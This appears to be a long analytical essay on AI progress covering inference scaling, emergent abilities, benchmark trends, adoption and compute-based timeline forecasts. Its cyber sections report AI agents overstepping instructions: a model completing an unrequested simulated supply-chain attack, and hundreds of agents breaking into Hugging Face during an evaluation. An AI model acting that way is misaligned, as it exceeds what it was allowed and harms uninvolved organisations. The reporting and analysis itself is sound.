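Google DeepMind used search to train AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays Go. A neural network suggested promising moves and estimated who was winning. A search program ran the network thousands of times to look ahead, and the system played 25,000 games against itself this way. Training then adjusted the network to predict the moves the search had chosen and the results of the games, and the cycle repeated. After 40 days and 29 million games, the system with search had an Elo rating, a measure of playing strength, of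 5,185, compared with 3,739 for the version of AlphaGo that beat the champion Lee Sedol. Without search, the final network scored 3,055, the level of a professional player.

Ord thinks a similar cycle could speed up progress in language models, but he is unsure it would work. Improvement might stop early, each round might take too long, and few tasks are as easy to judge as a game of Go. When he wrote in October 2025, no company was known to have made the full cycle work for language models, though distillation, one half of the cycle, was already common.

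If companies use extra inference mainly to serve customers, they can spread the work over many smaller data centres, which makes chip export controls and the monitoring of large sites less effective. The extra inference also weakens the link between a model's training compute and what it can do, which is a problem for laws based on training compute. If companies use the extra inference in training, it counts towards the model's training compute, but the resulting model may stay inside the company. Ord notes that the EU's threshold triggers oversight only when a company puts the model on the European market. Outsiders might then not know how capable the best systems were, or whether progress was speeding up.

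In practice companies do both, and each affects the other. Distillation moves part of the cost of reasoning from customers to the developer, so heavy inference during training is one reason customers' prices fall. A company can also spend more on running a released model than any customer would pay. Either way, a company may have the best results well before anyone else can get them.

### Testing models and limiting misuse

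A test shows what a model can do with a particular amount of inference compute, so a test that uses little compute could miss abilities that a determined user would find. If a regulator had set a limit of 50% on the AIME, o1 would have been well below it at the lowest compute shown on OpenAI's chart and would have reached it with about ten times as much. Testers can try several amounts of compute and extrapolate, but they can't be sure where performance levels off, and better tools may later raise that level. Ord notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI already requires developers to take inference compute into account.

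High running costs discourage a fraudster who needs millions of cheap conversations, but they are much less of an obstacle to someone who needs a few very good answers, such as information that would help in obtaining a biological weapon. A government or a large criminal group could pay even $50,000 an answer. Inference scaling also increases the number of models that might be good enough for this kind of misuse, including open-weight models that no company can withdraw.

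This protection weakens as costs fall, but it is hard to say how quickly because estimates conflict. If costs fall 13-fold a year, a $50,000 task would cost less than $4,000 after one year and about $300 after two. If they fall 40% a year, as Zhu estimates, it would still cost $18,000 after two years. Costs may also fall suddenly, because the release of a single efficient model can lower the price for everyone.

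## Do AI capabilities jump?

A capability jump is a gain much larger than the earlier trend on the same measure predicted. People who warn of jumps may mean that models suddenly gain a particular skill, that overall progress has left its trend, or that AI's effects on society will arrive all at once. Each claim needs its own evidence, because a model can start passing a test it used to fail without changing the economy, and a skill that improves steadily can cause sudden harm once it reaches the level an attacker needs.

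### Skills that seem to appear suddenly

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models. For example, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on simple arithmetic until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, then improved sharply. If dangerous skills arrive this way, a slightly larger model could have a dangerous skill that tests of its predecessor gave no sign of.

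Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring rule often creates the jump. Exact-match scoring, for instance, gives no credit for a sum with one wrong digit. Suppose a task has 50 steps, every step must be right, and mistakes are independent. If the model gets each step right with probability p, it completes the task with probability p^50:

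| Accuracy per step | Average steps right | Whole task right |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 45 | 0.5% |
| 92% | 46 | 1.5% |
| 94% | 47 | 4.5% |
| 96% | 48 | 13.0% |
| 98% | 49 | 36.4% |
| 99% | 49.5 | 60.5% |

The underlying skill improves smoothly throughout. Each extra percentage point of accuracy multiplies the success rate by about 1.7, but this adds only 0.4 points at the top of the table and 24 at the bottom. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the extreme case, a test with a pass mark, where the score rises gradually but the result changes suddenly from fail to pass.

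Small tests exaggerate jumps in capability. A model that completes 0.5% of tasks has about a 60% chance of failing every task in a set of 100, so a test of that size can easily miss its skill. Schaeffer and colleagues found that larger test sets revealed some skill in models that had appeared to have none. They also traced more than 92% of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tests, to two scoring rules. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes claimed abilities that no longer appear suddenly under a smoother measure.

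Later work made some skills easier to forecast. In one method, PassUntil, researchers keep sampling answers until the model gets one right, which lets them measure very low success rates. A model with a 0.5% success rate needs about 200 attempts on average. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* cites a study of 31 models and twelve benchmarks that found a correlation of about −0.95 between a model's error in predicting text and its test scores. Before releasing GPT-4, OpenAI forecast its average result on a coding test from models that used a thousandth of the compute. But Krajewski and colleagues note that results on individual problems sometimes got worse with scale even when the average rose smoothly.

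Scoring rules don't explain every apparent jump. Du and colleagues (2024) found that some abilities appear only once a model's pretraining loss falls below a particular level, even on smooth measures. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how models work internally, describes studies that found sharp transitions within a single training run, both in the loss on individual examples and in models' internal representations. These findings are harder to dismiss as artefacts of scoring, but a sharp change inside a model need not produce a noticeable new skill. According to the survey, it is still unclear which changes in behaviour reflect real changes in the mechanism.

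I think both sides of this dispute can mislead a regulator. If an attack takes 50 correct steps, the attacker cares only about the last column of the table, and the rise from 0.5% to 60.5% is a real increase in danger. Schaeffer's argument implies that someone could have predicted this rise by measuring performance on the individual steps. But they would need to know in advance which steps matter, and would often need the probabilities a model gives to its answers, which outside testers may not get.

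### Measures of overall progress

A sudden gain in one skill can disappear in an average over many skills, so claims about overall progress need broader measures. The main broad measures conflict with each other. They include results from METR and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models.

| Measure | Change in pace | Break or steady trend |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | From about 8 points a year to about 15 | Break in 2024, roughly steady since |
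| METR's 50% time horizon | About 40% faster from October 2024 | Break in 2024, hard to read since early 2026 |
| Epoch's mathematics index | Faster with reasoning models | Break in 2024 |
| WeirdML, a test of machine-learning code | None found | Steady |
| AISI's cyber tasks | Above the earlier trend in 2026 | Possible recent break |
| ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games | From 0.5% to 62.7% in about six months | Too new to have an earlier trend |
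| Anthropic's version of the Epoch index | About 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 | Probable break, size uncertain |

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Benchmarks stop being informative once models get nearly full marks, and two models may not have taken the same tests. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets around this by estimating the capability of each model and the difficulty of each benchmark together. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, sets out the method. In simplified form:

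expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's capability, b is the benchmark's difficulty, and a controls how sharply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty is expected to score 50%. Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, which fixes the scale for every other model.

Epoch AI found that the best score rose about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards. In a later update, it reported a pace of 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, and 6 a year for models without reasoning. The best score also jumped from 130 in June 2024 to 142.7 that December, a gain of nearly 13 points in six months. At the old pace, it would have gained about four.

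Progress has looked fairly steady since then. The best score reached 155.1 in December 2025, and GPT-6 Astra scored 166 in September 2026, according to Lee in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Scores rose about 13 points a year up to December 2025 and about 15 points a year after that. Epoch's intervals for recent models extend roughly three points either side, so the difference could easily be noise. The overall score also doesn't show differences between fields. Astra scored 170 in mathematics but 164 in software engineering, where the slightly older Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167.

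The size of the 2024 break depends partly on where the comparison starts. GPT-4 scored about 126.2 in March 2023, about 13 points more than the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo. Nearly a year later, the best score was still 126.5. Including this plateau in the earlier period makes later progress look faster by comparison. Starting before GPT-4 would reduce this effect, but Epoch advises caution about its estimates from before 2023.

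Epoch AI found a steeper trend for reasoning models by fitting eight types of curve to early data and checking how well each predicted the next six months. Several curves with continuing acceleration did nearly as well as separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models, so Epoch couldn't tell from this test whether progress had changed pace once or kept speeding up. The newer ECI scores fit a single change better than continuing acceleration.

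WeirdML showed no acceleration. It gives a model five attempts to submit working code without outside tools, and Epoch suggests that companies haven't focused their reinforcement learning on such conditions. But WeirdML has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which makes an acceleration hard to detect. The three measures that did show acceleration (the ECI, METR's time horizons and the mathematics index) mostly cover programming and mathematics, where computers can easily check answers, so they are weak evidence of faster progress elsewhere.

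Steady growth in the ECI can mean exponential growth in a more practical measure, such as the length of tasks that models can complete. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives a rule of thumb that every five ECI points double the length of task that models complete 80% of the time. By that rule, a gain of 14 points a year means a sevenfold increase in task length each year. *General capability*, a forum essay, argues more broadly that a benchmark score could relate to the capabilities people care about in almost any way. That seems right for a single score, so it is useful to also have a measure in units people understand, such as task length.

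### METR's time horizons

METR times skilled people on software tasks, has AI models attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve relating a model's success rate to the time a person needs. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which the curve predicts a 50% success rate. A model with a 12-hour horizon may need much less than 12 hours to finish a task of that length.

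*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives horizons of 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The horizon therefore doubled every 6.3 months between the first two models and every 3.4 months between the last two. But METR's interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. At the low end, the horizon would still have doubled every 4.8 months, faster than before, but the interval spans 3.7 doublings, or about a year of progress at the recent pace. These calculations also treat the earlier scores as exact. Epoch AI, using more of the data, finds a 40% acceleration in October 2024.

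The choice of tasks also affects how fast progress appears to be. When METR (2026) introduced a larger task suite in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although the models themselves had not changed. Its time-horizon estimates fell by 35% and 57% for two versions of GPT-4 and rose by 55% for GPT-5.

Since then, the models have become nearly too capable for the tests to measure. To find an upper limit for a model, METR needs enough tasks that the model fails. Claude Mythos Preview reached a time horizon of at least 16 hours in the spring of 2026, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current task suite. That result is compatible with a large jump but isn't evidence of one, and the chart can't show whether later models continued the trend or departed from it.

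Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that programs score the tasks, that models rarely have to conserve a scarce resource or work with other agents, and that few tasks punish a single mistake severely. Witkin also argues that METR compared the models with a very small and unrepresentative group of people. These are good reasons to doubt that a 12-hour horizon means a model can do 12 hours of ordinary work, but weaker reasons to doubt the growth rate. If METR's human times were all twice as long as they should be, the horizons would be too, but the doubling time would stay the same. The growth rate would be wrong only if the error were larger for long tasks than for short ones, which is possible because METR has fewer timings for long tasks.

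The success rate matters more. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, points out that 50% is a low bar, and that there is plenty of room for improvement on the same tasks at 80% or 95%. According to Naam, Mythos Preview's horizon at 80% success was about 4 hours. If its 50% horizon is 16 hours, both figures fit a curve on which the odds of success are 16 hours divided by the length of the task. The model would then succeed 95% of the time on tasks of about 50 minutes, and 99% of the time on tasks of about 10 minutes. METR doesn't have the data to confirm those last two figures, but the calculation suggests how much the 16-hour figure depends on accepting a 50% failure rate.

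### Cyberattacks and unfamiliar games

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) found that recent models did better on its cyber tasks than the earlier trend predicted. Outside the laboratory, Epoch AI reported that disclosures of software flaws rose sharply after Claude Mythos arrived, and it treats the rise as a sign that AI is finding flaws at scale. More people may also have been looking for flaws, so the number of disclosures doesn't directly measure the models' skill.

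A newer AISI result is more dramatic but harder to interpret. The Next Web reported in September 2026 that a version of GPT-6 Astra, tested before release with OpenAI's cyber safeguards off, completed a simulated attack through a software supplier in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Nobody had asked either model to attack those targets, so the 4.6-fold increase could come from greater skill or from greater readiness to overstep instructions.

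The largest gain is on ARC-AGI-3, a test that places a model in unfamiliar games without explaining the rules. People can solve all of the games. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, recorded a best score of about 0.5% when the test came out in March 2026. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September.

The test was too new to have an earlier trend against which to judge this apparent jump. Percentages also exaggerate changes in the middle of the scale. Measured by the logarithm of the odds of success, scores rose by about 1.1 units a month from 0.5% to 30.2%, and by about 1.0 a month from 30.2% to 62.7%. Three scores from different companies are far too few to establish a trend, but they fit fast, steady improvement at least as well as a sudden leap.

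On the same day, Astra also scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 with a different harness, the software that passes information to a model and manages its memory. The 62.7% came from the standard harness that ARC Prize uses to compare companies. The harness used for the 99.9% included memory-management features that OpenAI had designed. Comparing July's 30.2% with September's 99.9% would therefore count a change of harness as progress between models. The higher score still matters in practice, because an attacker or a business can use whichever harness works best.

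### Acceleration inside AI companies

The best evidence of a break after 2024 is METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's estimate of this ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method of analysis, and was 1.4 when models from all developers were included. METR suggested that the lower figure may be because Anthropic's earlier models were better than their scores indicated, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

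Anthropic was also catching up. In October 2025 its best public model was 3.4 points behind the leader on the ECI, and by June 2026 it had the leading model. Its best public score rose 15.6 points over those eight months while the overall best rose 12.2, so about a fifth of its gain came from closing the gap. Mowshowitz notes that the public models alone could suggest a single step up at Mythos and otherwise no change of pace, but that the unreleased internal models make this reading much harder to defend. Infobae reports that an earlier Anthropic estimate, which left out the newest internal models, put the acceleration at 1.7 times.

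Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the evidence Anthropic removed had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. A break seems likely to me, but 1.4 and 1.9 are both reasonable estimates of its size, and they have very different implications if the pace continues.

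AI models look much less capable in data on how AI companies use them. Naam compares the length of task that models complete 80% of the time in real work with the length estimated from benchmark scores. In real work, it is about 9 minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI, and the benchmark-based estimates are 41 and 33 times as long. The 16-minute figure is higher than OpenAI's own because Naam adjusted it for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. At METR's recent doubling time, a 33-fold gap equals about 22 months of progress. But Naam argues that the gap is widening, because from June to October 2026 the length of task that models could complete in real work at OpenAI grew much more slowly than forecast.

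Part of the gap arises because METR bases its times on generally skilled programmers, while an expert who already knows the project might be up to ten times faster. A tenfold difference would reduce a 33-fold gap to about threefold. Researchers probably also give better models harder work, which could hold down the success rate at a given task length even as the models improve. Neither explanation justifies treating a 16-hour benchmark horizon as two days of a researcher's work.

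Epoch AI found a similar gap when it tested six models, including the two highest scorers on the ECI, on real tasks from its own work. None met the standard it expects of employees (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). The test is recent, but it is one organisation judging its own kind of work. The result fits Naam's argument better than it fits the idea that benchmark gains turn directly into finished work.

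### Slow adoption and sudden harm

Even a real jump in capability may change society slowly. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University distinguish between inventing AI methods, developing useful products, and people and organisations adopting them. They expect adoption to take decades. Electric motors didn't raise factory productivity much until owners had redesigned their buildings and reorganised the work, which took about 40 years. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be even slower where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine, because organisations need evidence that a system is reliable and regulators often demand it.

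Counting users can overstate how far AI has spread. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a 2024 survey in which 40% of American adults used generative AI, but this use took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Newer figures show adoption growing without a matching rise in output. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported in August 2026 that the share of US companies using AI had risen from 18% to 22% over eight months. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier, but the share reporting any effect on profits stayed at 37%.

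Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised software developers' coding activity by up to 180%, but releases of finished software rose by only 30%, and downloads didn't rise to match. Writing code had become much faster, but testing it, deciding what to build and finding users had not. *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* (Faster, Please!) makes the related point that managers may not hand over important work just because a model has set a new record.

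Spending on AI has grown much faster than these effects. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. But combined growth can accelerate even if each company grows at a constant rate. Suppose one company earns $10 billion and grows 3.5-fold a year, while another earns $1 billion and grows tenfold. Their combined revenue grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third, because the faster company makes up more of the total. Todd sees this pattern in the figures for OpenAI and Anthropic.

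The usual reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that some harms don't depend on wide adoption. One criminal group with a capable model can attack thousands of organisations that have never used AI. A company can also use an unreleased model in its own research, as Anthropic does. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that no customer had adopted broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a cyber evaluation. METR's investigation that August found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack.

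AI can help defenders too, and Narayanan and Kapoor think that tools for finding software flaws have often helped defenders more than attackers. This is plausible for large software companies, which can find and fix their own flaws before anyone else finds them. It is less reassuring for hospitals and small towns, which have to install the fixes, and many will do so late if adoption is slow. So although the argument about slow diffusion is strong for wages, productivity and most jobs, slow diffusion could make the problem of cyberattacks worse.

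### The sceptics' record

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of large language models, now accepts that models have become very good at coding. In May 2026 he objected that METR's chart covers software tasks and uses too low a standard of reliability, so it is weak evidence about general intelligence. He noted that Mythos Preview was close to the existing trend on the ECI. He also thinks much of the recent progress comes from combining language models with older symbolic tools, such as programs that run and check code, rather than from making the models larger.

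Marcus's best-known forecast, the March 2022 essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, failed badly as a prediction about AI's overall progress. GPT-4 appeared a year later, and systems built on deep learning have since gone from tasks of a few minutes to tasks of many hours. Marcus says the essay was about the limits of pure scaling. That narrower claim has some support, since models without reasoning improved less than half as fast on the ECI as the overall frontier. But reasoning models also use deep learning, and developers train them with a great deal of compute, so their success does little to support his doubts about the whole approach.

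Yann LeCun, a deep learning pioneer and Meta's former chief AI scientist, still says that large language models are "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, as Alliancy reported in September 2026. He argues that predicting text doesn't give a system an adequate model of how the world works. In a 2022 interview, he said that even a "GPT-5000" would not learn from text that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Chatbots were answering such questions correctly within about a year. This refutes the prediction as he stated it, though it doesn't prove that chatbots understand physics as people do.

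LeCun also argued in 2023 that mistakes would limit long answers. If each token has an independent chance e of making the answer irretrievably wrong, the chance that the answer is still right after n tokens is (1 − e)^n, which shrinks exponentially. The 50-step example uses this formula. At 99% accuracy per step, a model would complete a 1,000-step task about once in 23,000 attempts. The mathematics is correct, but the length of the tasks models complete has grown exponentially because current models make fewer mistakes and can often notice and fix the ones they make.

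Some of the sceptics' other claims have held up better. Reliability is still a serious weakness, as the gap between the 50% and 80% time horizons shows, and models still do worse at ordinary work than on benchmarks. They may also be weak at learning on the job. In July 2026, Epoch AI introduced EBR-bench, which tests whether models get better at a complex board game by playing it repeatedly, and the first results suggest that they learn poorly from experience. LeCun's broader claim about human-level intelligence remains untested, because people disagree about what would count as reaching it.

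## Forecasting capability from compute

To predict from compute when AI will gain a capability, forecasters estimate how much effective compute the capability requires, project how much the leading developer will have each year, and find the first year when that developer will have enough. Since nobody knows the requirement exactly, forecasters usually give it a range of values, which produces a probability for each year instead of a single date.

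### A worked example

Suppose a capability needs 1,000 times the effective compute that the leading developer has at the start of 2027. If effective compute multiplies by G each year, then

years until arrival = ln 1,000 ÷ ln G

If physical compute grows fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, G is 15 and the capability arrives after 2.6 years, in mid-2029. If physical growth falls to twofold a year and efficiency still triples, G is 6 and the capability arrives in late 2030. But efficiency growth may slow too, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. If the logarithm of its annual growth factor falls in the same proportion as that of physical compute, efficiency rises only 1.6-fold a year and the capability arrives at the end of 2032.

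| Yearly growth (compute × efficiency) | Years to 100× | Years to 1,000× | Years to 10,000× | Chance by end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 3 = 15 | 1.7 | 2.6 | 3.4 | 96% |
| 2 × 3 = 6 | 2.6 | 3.9 | 5.1 | 54% |
| 2 × 1.6 = 3.2 | 3.9 | 5.9 | 7.9 | 17% |

For the last column, the requirement follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, centred on 1,000. The requirement has about a two-thirds chance of lying between 100 and 10,000.

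The faster effective compute grows, the less an error in estimating how much a capability requires changes its forecast date. A 1,000-fold error shifts the date by 2.6 years if effective compute grows 15-fold each year, but by ten years if it only doubles. The timing of a slowdown also matters. If growth stays at 15-fold for two years and then drops to sixfold, the capability arrives only about three months late, because most of the increase has already happened.

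The weak point is the figure of 1,000. Measurements of compute can't supply it, so forecasters have had to get it from somewhere else.

### Biological anchors

*Draft report on AI timelines* (Ajeya Cotra, 2020) uses biological comparisons, called anchors, to estimate the computation needed for transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. One anchor is the computation a human brain performs while a person grows up, which is about 10^24 FLOP (10^15 FLOP per second for 30 years, or about a billion seconds). Another is all the computation that animal nervous systems performed over the course of evolution, about 10^41 FLOP. The remaining anchors estimate the computation needed to train a neural network of roughly the brain's size, or one with about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes.

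According to Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*, Cotra divided 90% of her probability among these anchors and kept 10% for the possibility that all were far too low. After adding projections of spending, chip prices and algorithms, she arrived at a median of around 2050.

Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* discusses the objections of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, who argued that brains and computers use computation so differently that we can learn little about how much one needs from how much the other uses. Training Grok 4 took about 500 times the brain's 10^24 FLOP, and the model didn't transform the world, so 10^24 was at least too low when taken literally as the amount needed for AI to do so.

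In *Roodman's Thoughts on Biological Anchors*, David Roodman objected to how Cotra combined her anchors. Suppose one anchor points to 10^28 FLOP and another to 10^36, each with a standard deviation of three orders of magnitude. If one anchor is right and the other irrelevant, a forecaster should average the two curves, which gives a 25% chance that 10^28 is enough. If both are independent, imprecise measurements of the same quantity, the forecaster should weight them by their precision, which gives a narrower curve centred on 10^32 and only a 3% chance that 10^28 is enough. The anchors fit neither description well, so the shape of the final forecast depended heavily on a choice of method that the evidence couldn't settle.

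The projection of algorithmic progress probably contributed more to the forecast's error. Cotra assumed that every two to three years, better algorithms would halve the compute needed. At one halving every two and a half years, efficiency would have risen about fivefold between 2020 and 2026. If it instead tripled every year, it rose about 730-fold.

In 2022 Cotra moved her median forecast to about 2040. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a later retrospective, credits her with foreseeing the importance of scale and the AI boom, but considers a date in the 2050s no longer plausible. It puts most current estimates between the late 2020s and the 2040s.

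Epoch AI later built a similar model, the Direct Approach, which uses scaling laws to estimate how much compute transformative AI would require. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* reports that the model's default inputs give a median arrival date of 2036 and a 70% chance of arrival by 2050. Those inputs simply extend past trends, and Epoch's staff did not adopt the result as their own view.

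### From partial to full automation

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, used the same approach to estimate how long AI would take to go from readily automating 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to readily automating 100%.

Davidson's best guess was that full automation needs about 10,000 times the effective compute of 20% automation. In his model, effective compute grows faster along the way because investors spend more as AI becomes more useful, and AI takes over part of the work of designing chips and algorithms. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* gives his result as about three years from 20% to 100%, with significantly superhuman AI within another year. Progress could therefore be continuous and still very fast.

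At 15-fold growth a year, a 10,000-fold gap takes 3.4 years to close even without help from AI. A 100-fold gap would take 1.7 years, and a millionfold gap 5.1. The speed of the transition therefore depends as much on the size of the gap as on the feedback loop, and Davidson had no direct way to measure the gap. The starting point is also hard to identify, because companies can count the tasks that AI does for them but not those it could readily do if they reorganised their work.

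### Extending measured performance

Forecasters can extend a trend in what AI models can do instead of estimating how many FLOP a capability will require. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) starts from o1's 50% time horizon of 39 minutes and doubles it every 218 days. On that trend, models would reach a one-month horizon (about 167 working hours) in late 2029, 4.8 years after o1's release.

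Models have been ahead of that schedule. The trend puts a 16-hour time horizon in September 2027, but Claude Mythos Preview reached it in spring 2026, about 17 months early. If growth continued from Mythos at the old pace, models would reach a one-month horizon in spring 2028. At METR's newer doubling time of 131 days, they would reach it in mid-2027. METR's researchers had expected limits on compute to slow the trend somewhat, but they also thought it would speed up once time horizons reached tens of hours, because AI would then automate a substantial part of AI research.

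This method still relies on assumptions about compute, but leaves them unstated. The past trend includes years of rapid growth in compute, and extending it assumes that something will sustain the same rate of progress. The method also needs a measure that stays reliable. METR's time horizons became unreliable above 16 hours, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that capabilities relevant to AI R&D were getting harder to measure.

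The two methods can be compared on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that multiplying effective compute by e adds 6.5 points, so a 1,000-fold increase would add about 45. At 15 points a year, that would take three years, close to the 2.6 years in the worked example. The methods roughly agree on the pace of progress, but nobody knows what a model with the resulting leading score, about 211, could do.

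### The AI Futures Project

The AI Futures Project, a small research group, combines the two methods. It is best known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research and rapidly becomes superhuman. The group's forecasting model tracks effective compute but uses measured performance to estimate how much compute is needed to reach each milestone. One milestone is the automated coder, an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human software engineers.

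The group first estimated the requirement for an automated coder from METR's time horizons. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project added two other measures, the revenue of the leading AI company and coding uplift, which is how many times faster programmers work with AI. In the simplest version of the uplift method, the extra speed, uplift minus one, grows exponentially:

months until arrival = doubling time × log₂((U − 1) ÷ (u − 1))

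Here u is today's uplift and U is the uplift at which an automated coder exists. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, put u at 2, U at 20 and the doubling time at five months. The formula then gives 21 months, or about May 2028. If u is instead 4, the productivity gain that Anthropic's staff reported, the date is September 2027. If u is 1.04, roughly Kokotajlo's lower bound, the date is spring 2030.

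Kokotajlo found it encouraging that all three measures gave similar dates. But he had chosen the parameters for all of them, and the group admits that its members may have unconsciously picked values that fit their existing views. Brendan Halstead, a colleague, thought the model was overconfident. It gave a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030, which he lowered to 60%.

The AI Futures Project's forecasts have moved quickly. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. METR's report on Anthropic followed in November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35%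 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development much.

Lifland and colleagues started from METR's estimates that Anthropic was progressing about 1.9 times as fast as before and that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Since 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, AI had sped up progress roughly 1.7-fold. They then extended several trends, including self-reported productivity and the share of Anthropic's research that AI carries out, which gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. When they ran their full model and kept only the simulated futures that matched that speed-up, the median was February 2027.

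That last result deserves little weight. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%. The February date therefore comes from a small, untested part of a model that had just been seriously wrong, and the group could not say with confidence why. The dates were later when the futures also had to match a smaller speed-up in May.

The other dates rely on much of the same evidence, so their agreement isn't strong confirmation. At the low end of METR's range, Anthropic progresses only 1.3 times as fast as before. If AI still caused 80% of that acceleration, it would speed up progress by a factor of about 1.24. That is within the 1.15 to 1.3 that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected for the year, according to Mowshowitz, so much of the reason for revising the forecasts would disappear.

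Outsiders can't settle the matter from METR's redacted report. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who thinks the report "is missing too much". It also quotes Cotra, now at METR, who finds that some evidence, read naively, implies extreme superintelligence within a year, though she too wants far more and better evidence. In 2020, her median forecast was three decades away.

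Even people who take the danger seriously disagree about 2027. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher that year somewhat under 50%, but without a slowdown, he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. Naam finds slower progress in real work at OpenAI, which supports a later date.

### Forecasts with less compute

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out what happens to the time horizon if compute growth falls. Their model has two parts. The first makes the time horizon Y depend on training compute C multiplied by algorithmic efficiency A:

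growth of Y = γ × (growth of C + growth of A)

The growth rates here are logarithmic, and γ measures how strongly the time horizon responds to effective compute. The second part describes where efficiency comes from. Researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, and ideas get harder to find as efficiency rises. After a period of adjustment,

growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of experimental compute

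where λ measures the return on experiments and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If training and experimental compute both grow at rate g, then

growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × g

Halving the growth of compute therefore halves the growth of the time horizon. This is the assumption behind the last row of the table in the worked example, where efficiency slowed along with compute.

To check the first part, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within Meta's Llama 3.1 family and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family. Each developer used nearly the same methods at every size. A single value of γ explained about 91% of the variation in time horizons, and 95% after an adjustment for how the developers had balanced model size and data. They estimated γ at about 0.45, so ten times the compute made the time horizon about 2.8 times as long. However, most of the time horizons were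 themselves estimates from other benchmarks, and they levelled off somewhat among the largest models.

The forecast uses OpenAI's 2025 projection of its own spending, under which compute growth continues at about the old rate until 2028 and then slows. A one-month horizon at 50% success arrives in 2033, instead of 2029 as the old trend implies. At 80% success, the delay is seven years. More demanding milestones are delayed further because more of the progress towards them has to happen after the slowdown. If returns to compute diminish, as the levelling off suggests they might, the delay to a one-week horizon grows from two years to seven.

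The main objection is to the second equation, which makes experimental compute the only input to algorithmic research. This rules out a runaway loop in which AI researchers improve algorithms without more chips. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge this and regard the model as accurate only until such a loop begins. Adding human researchers as an input changes little. When compute growth halves, the time horizon's growth falls by about 45% instead of 50%. A very rapid increase in AI research labour could matter much more.

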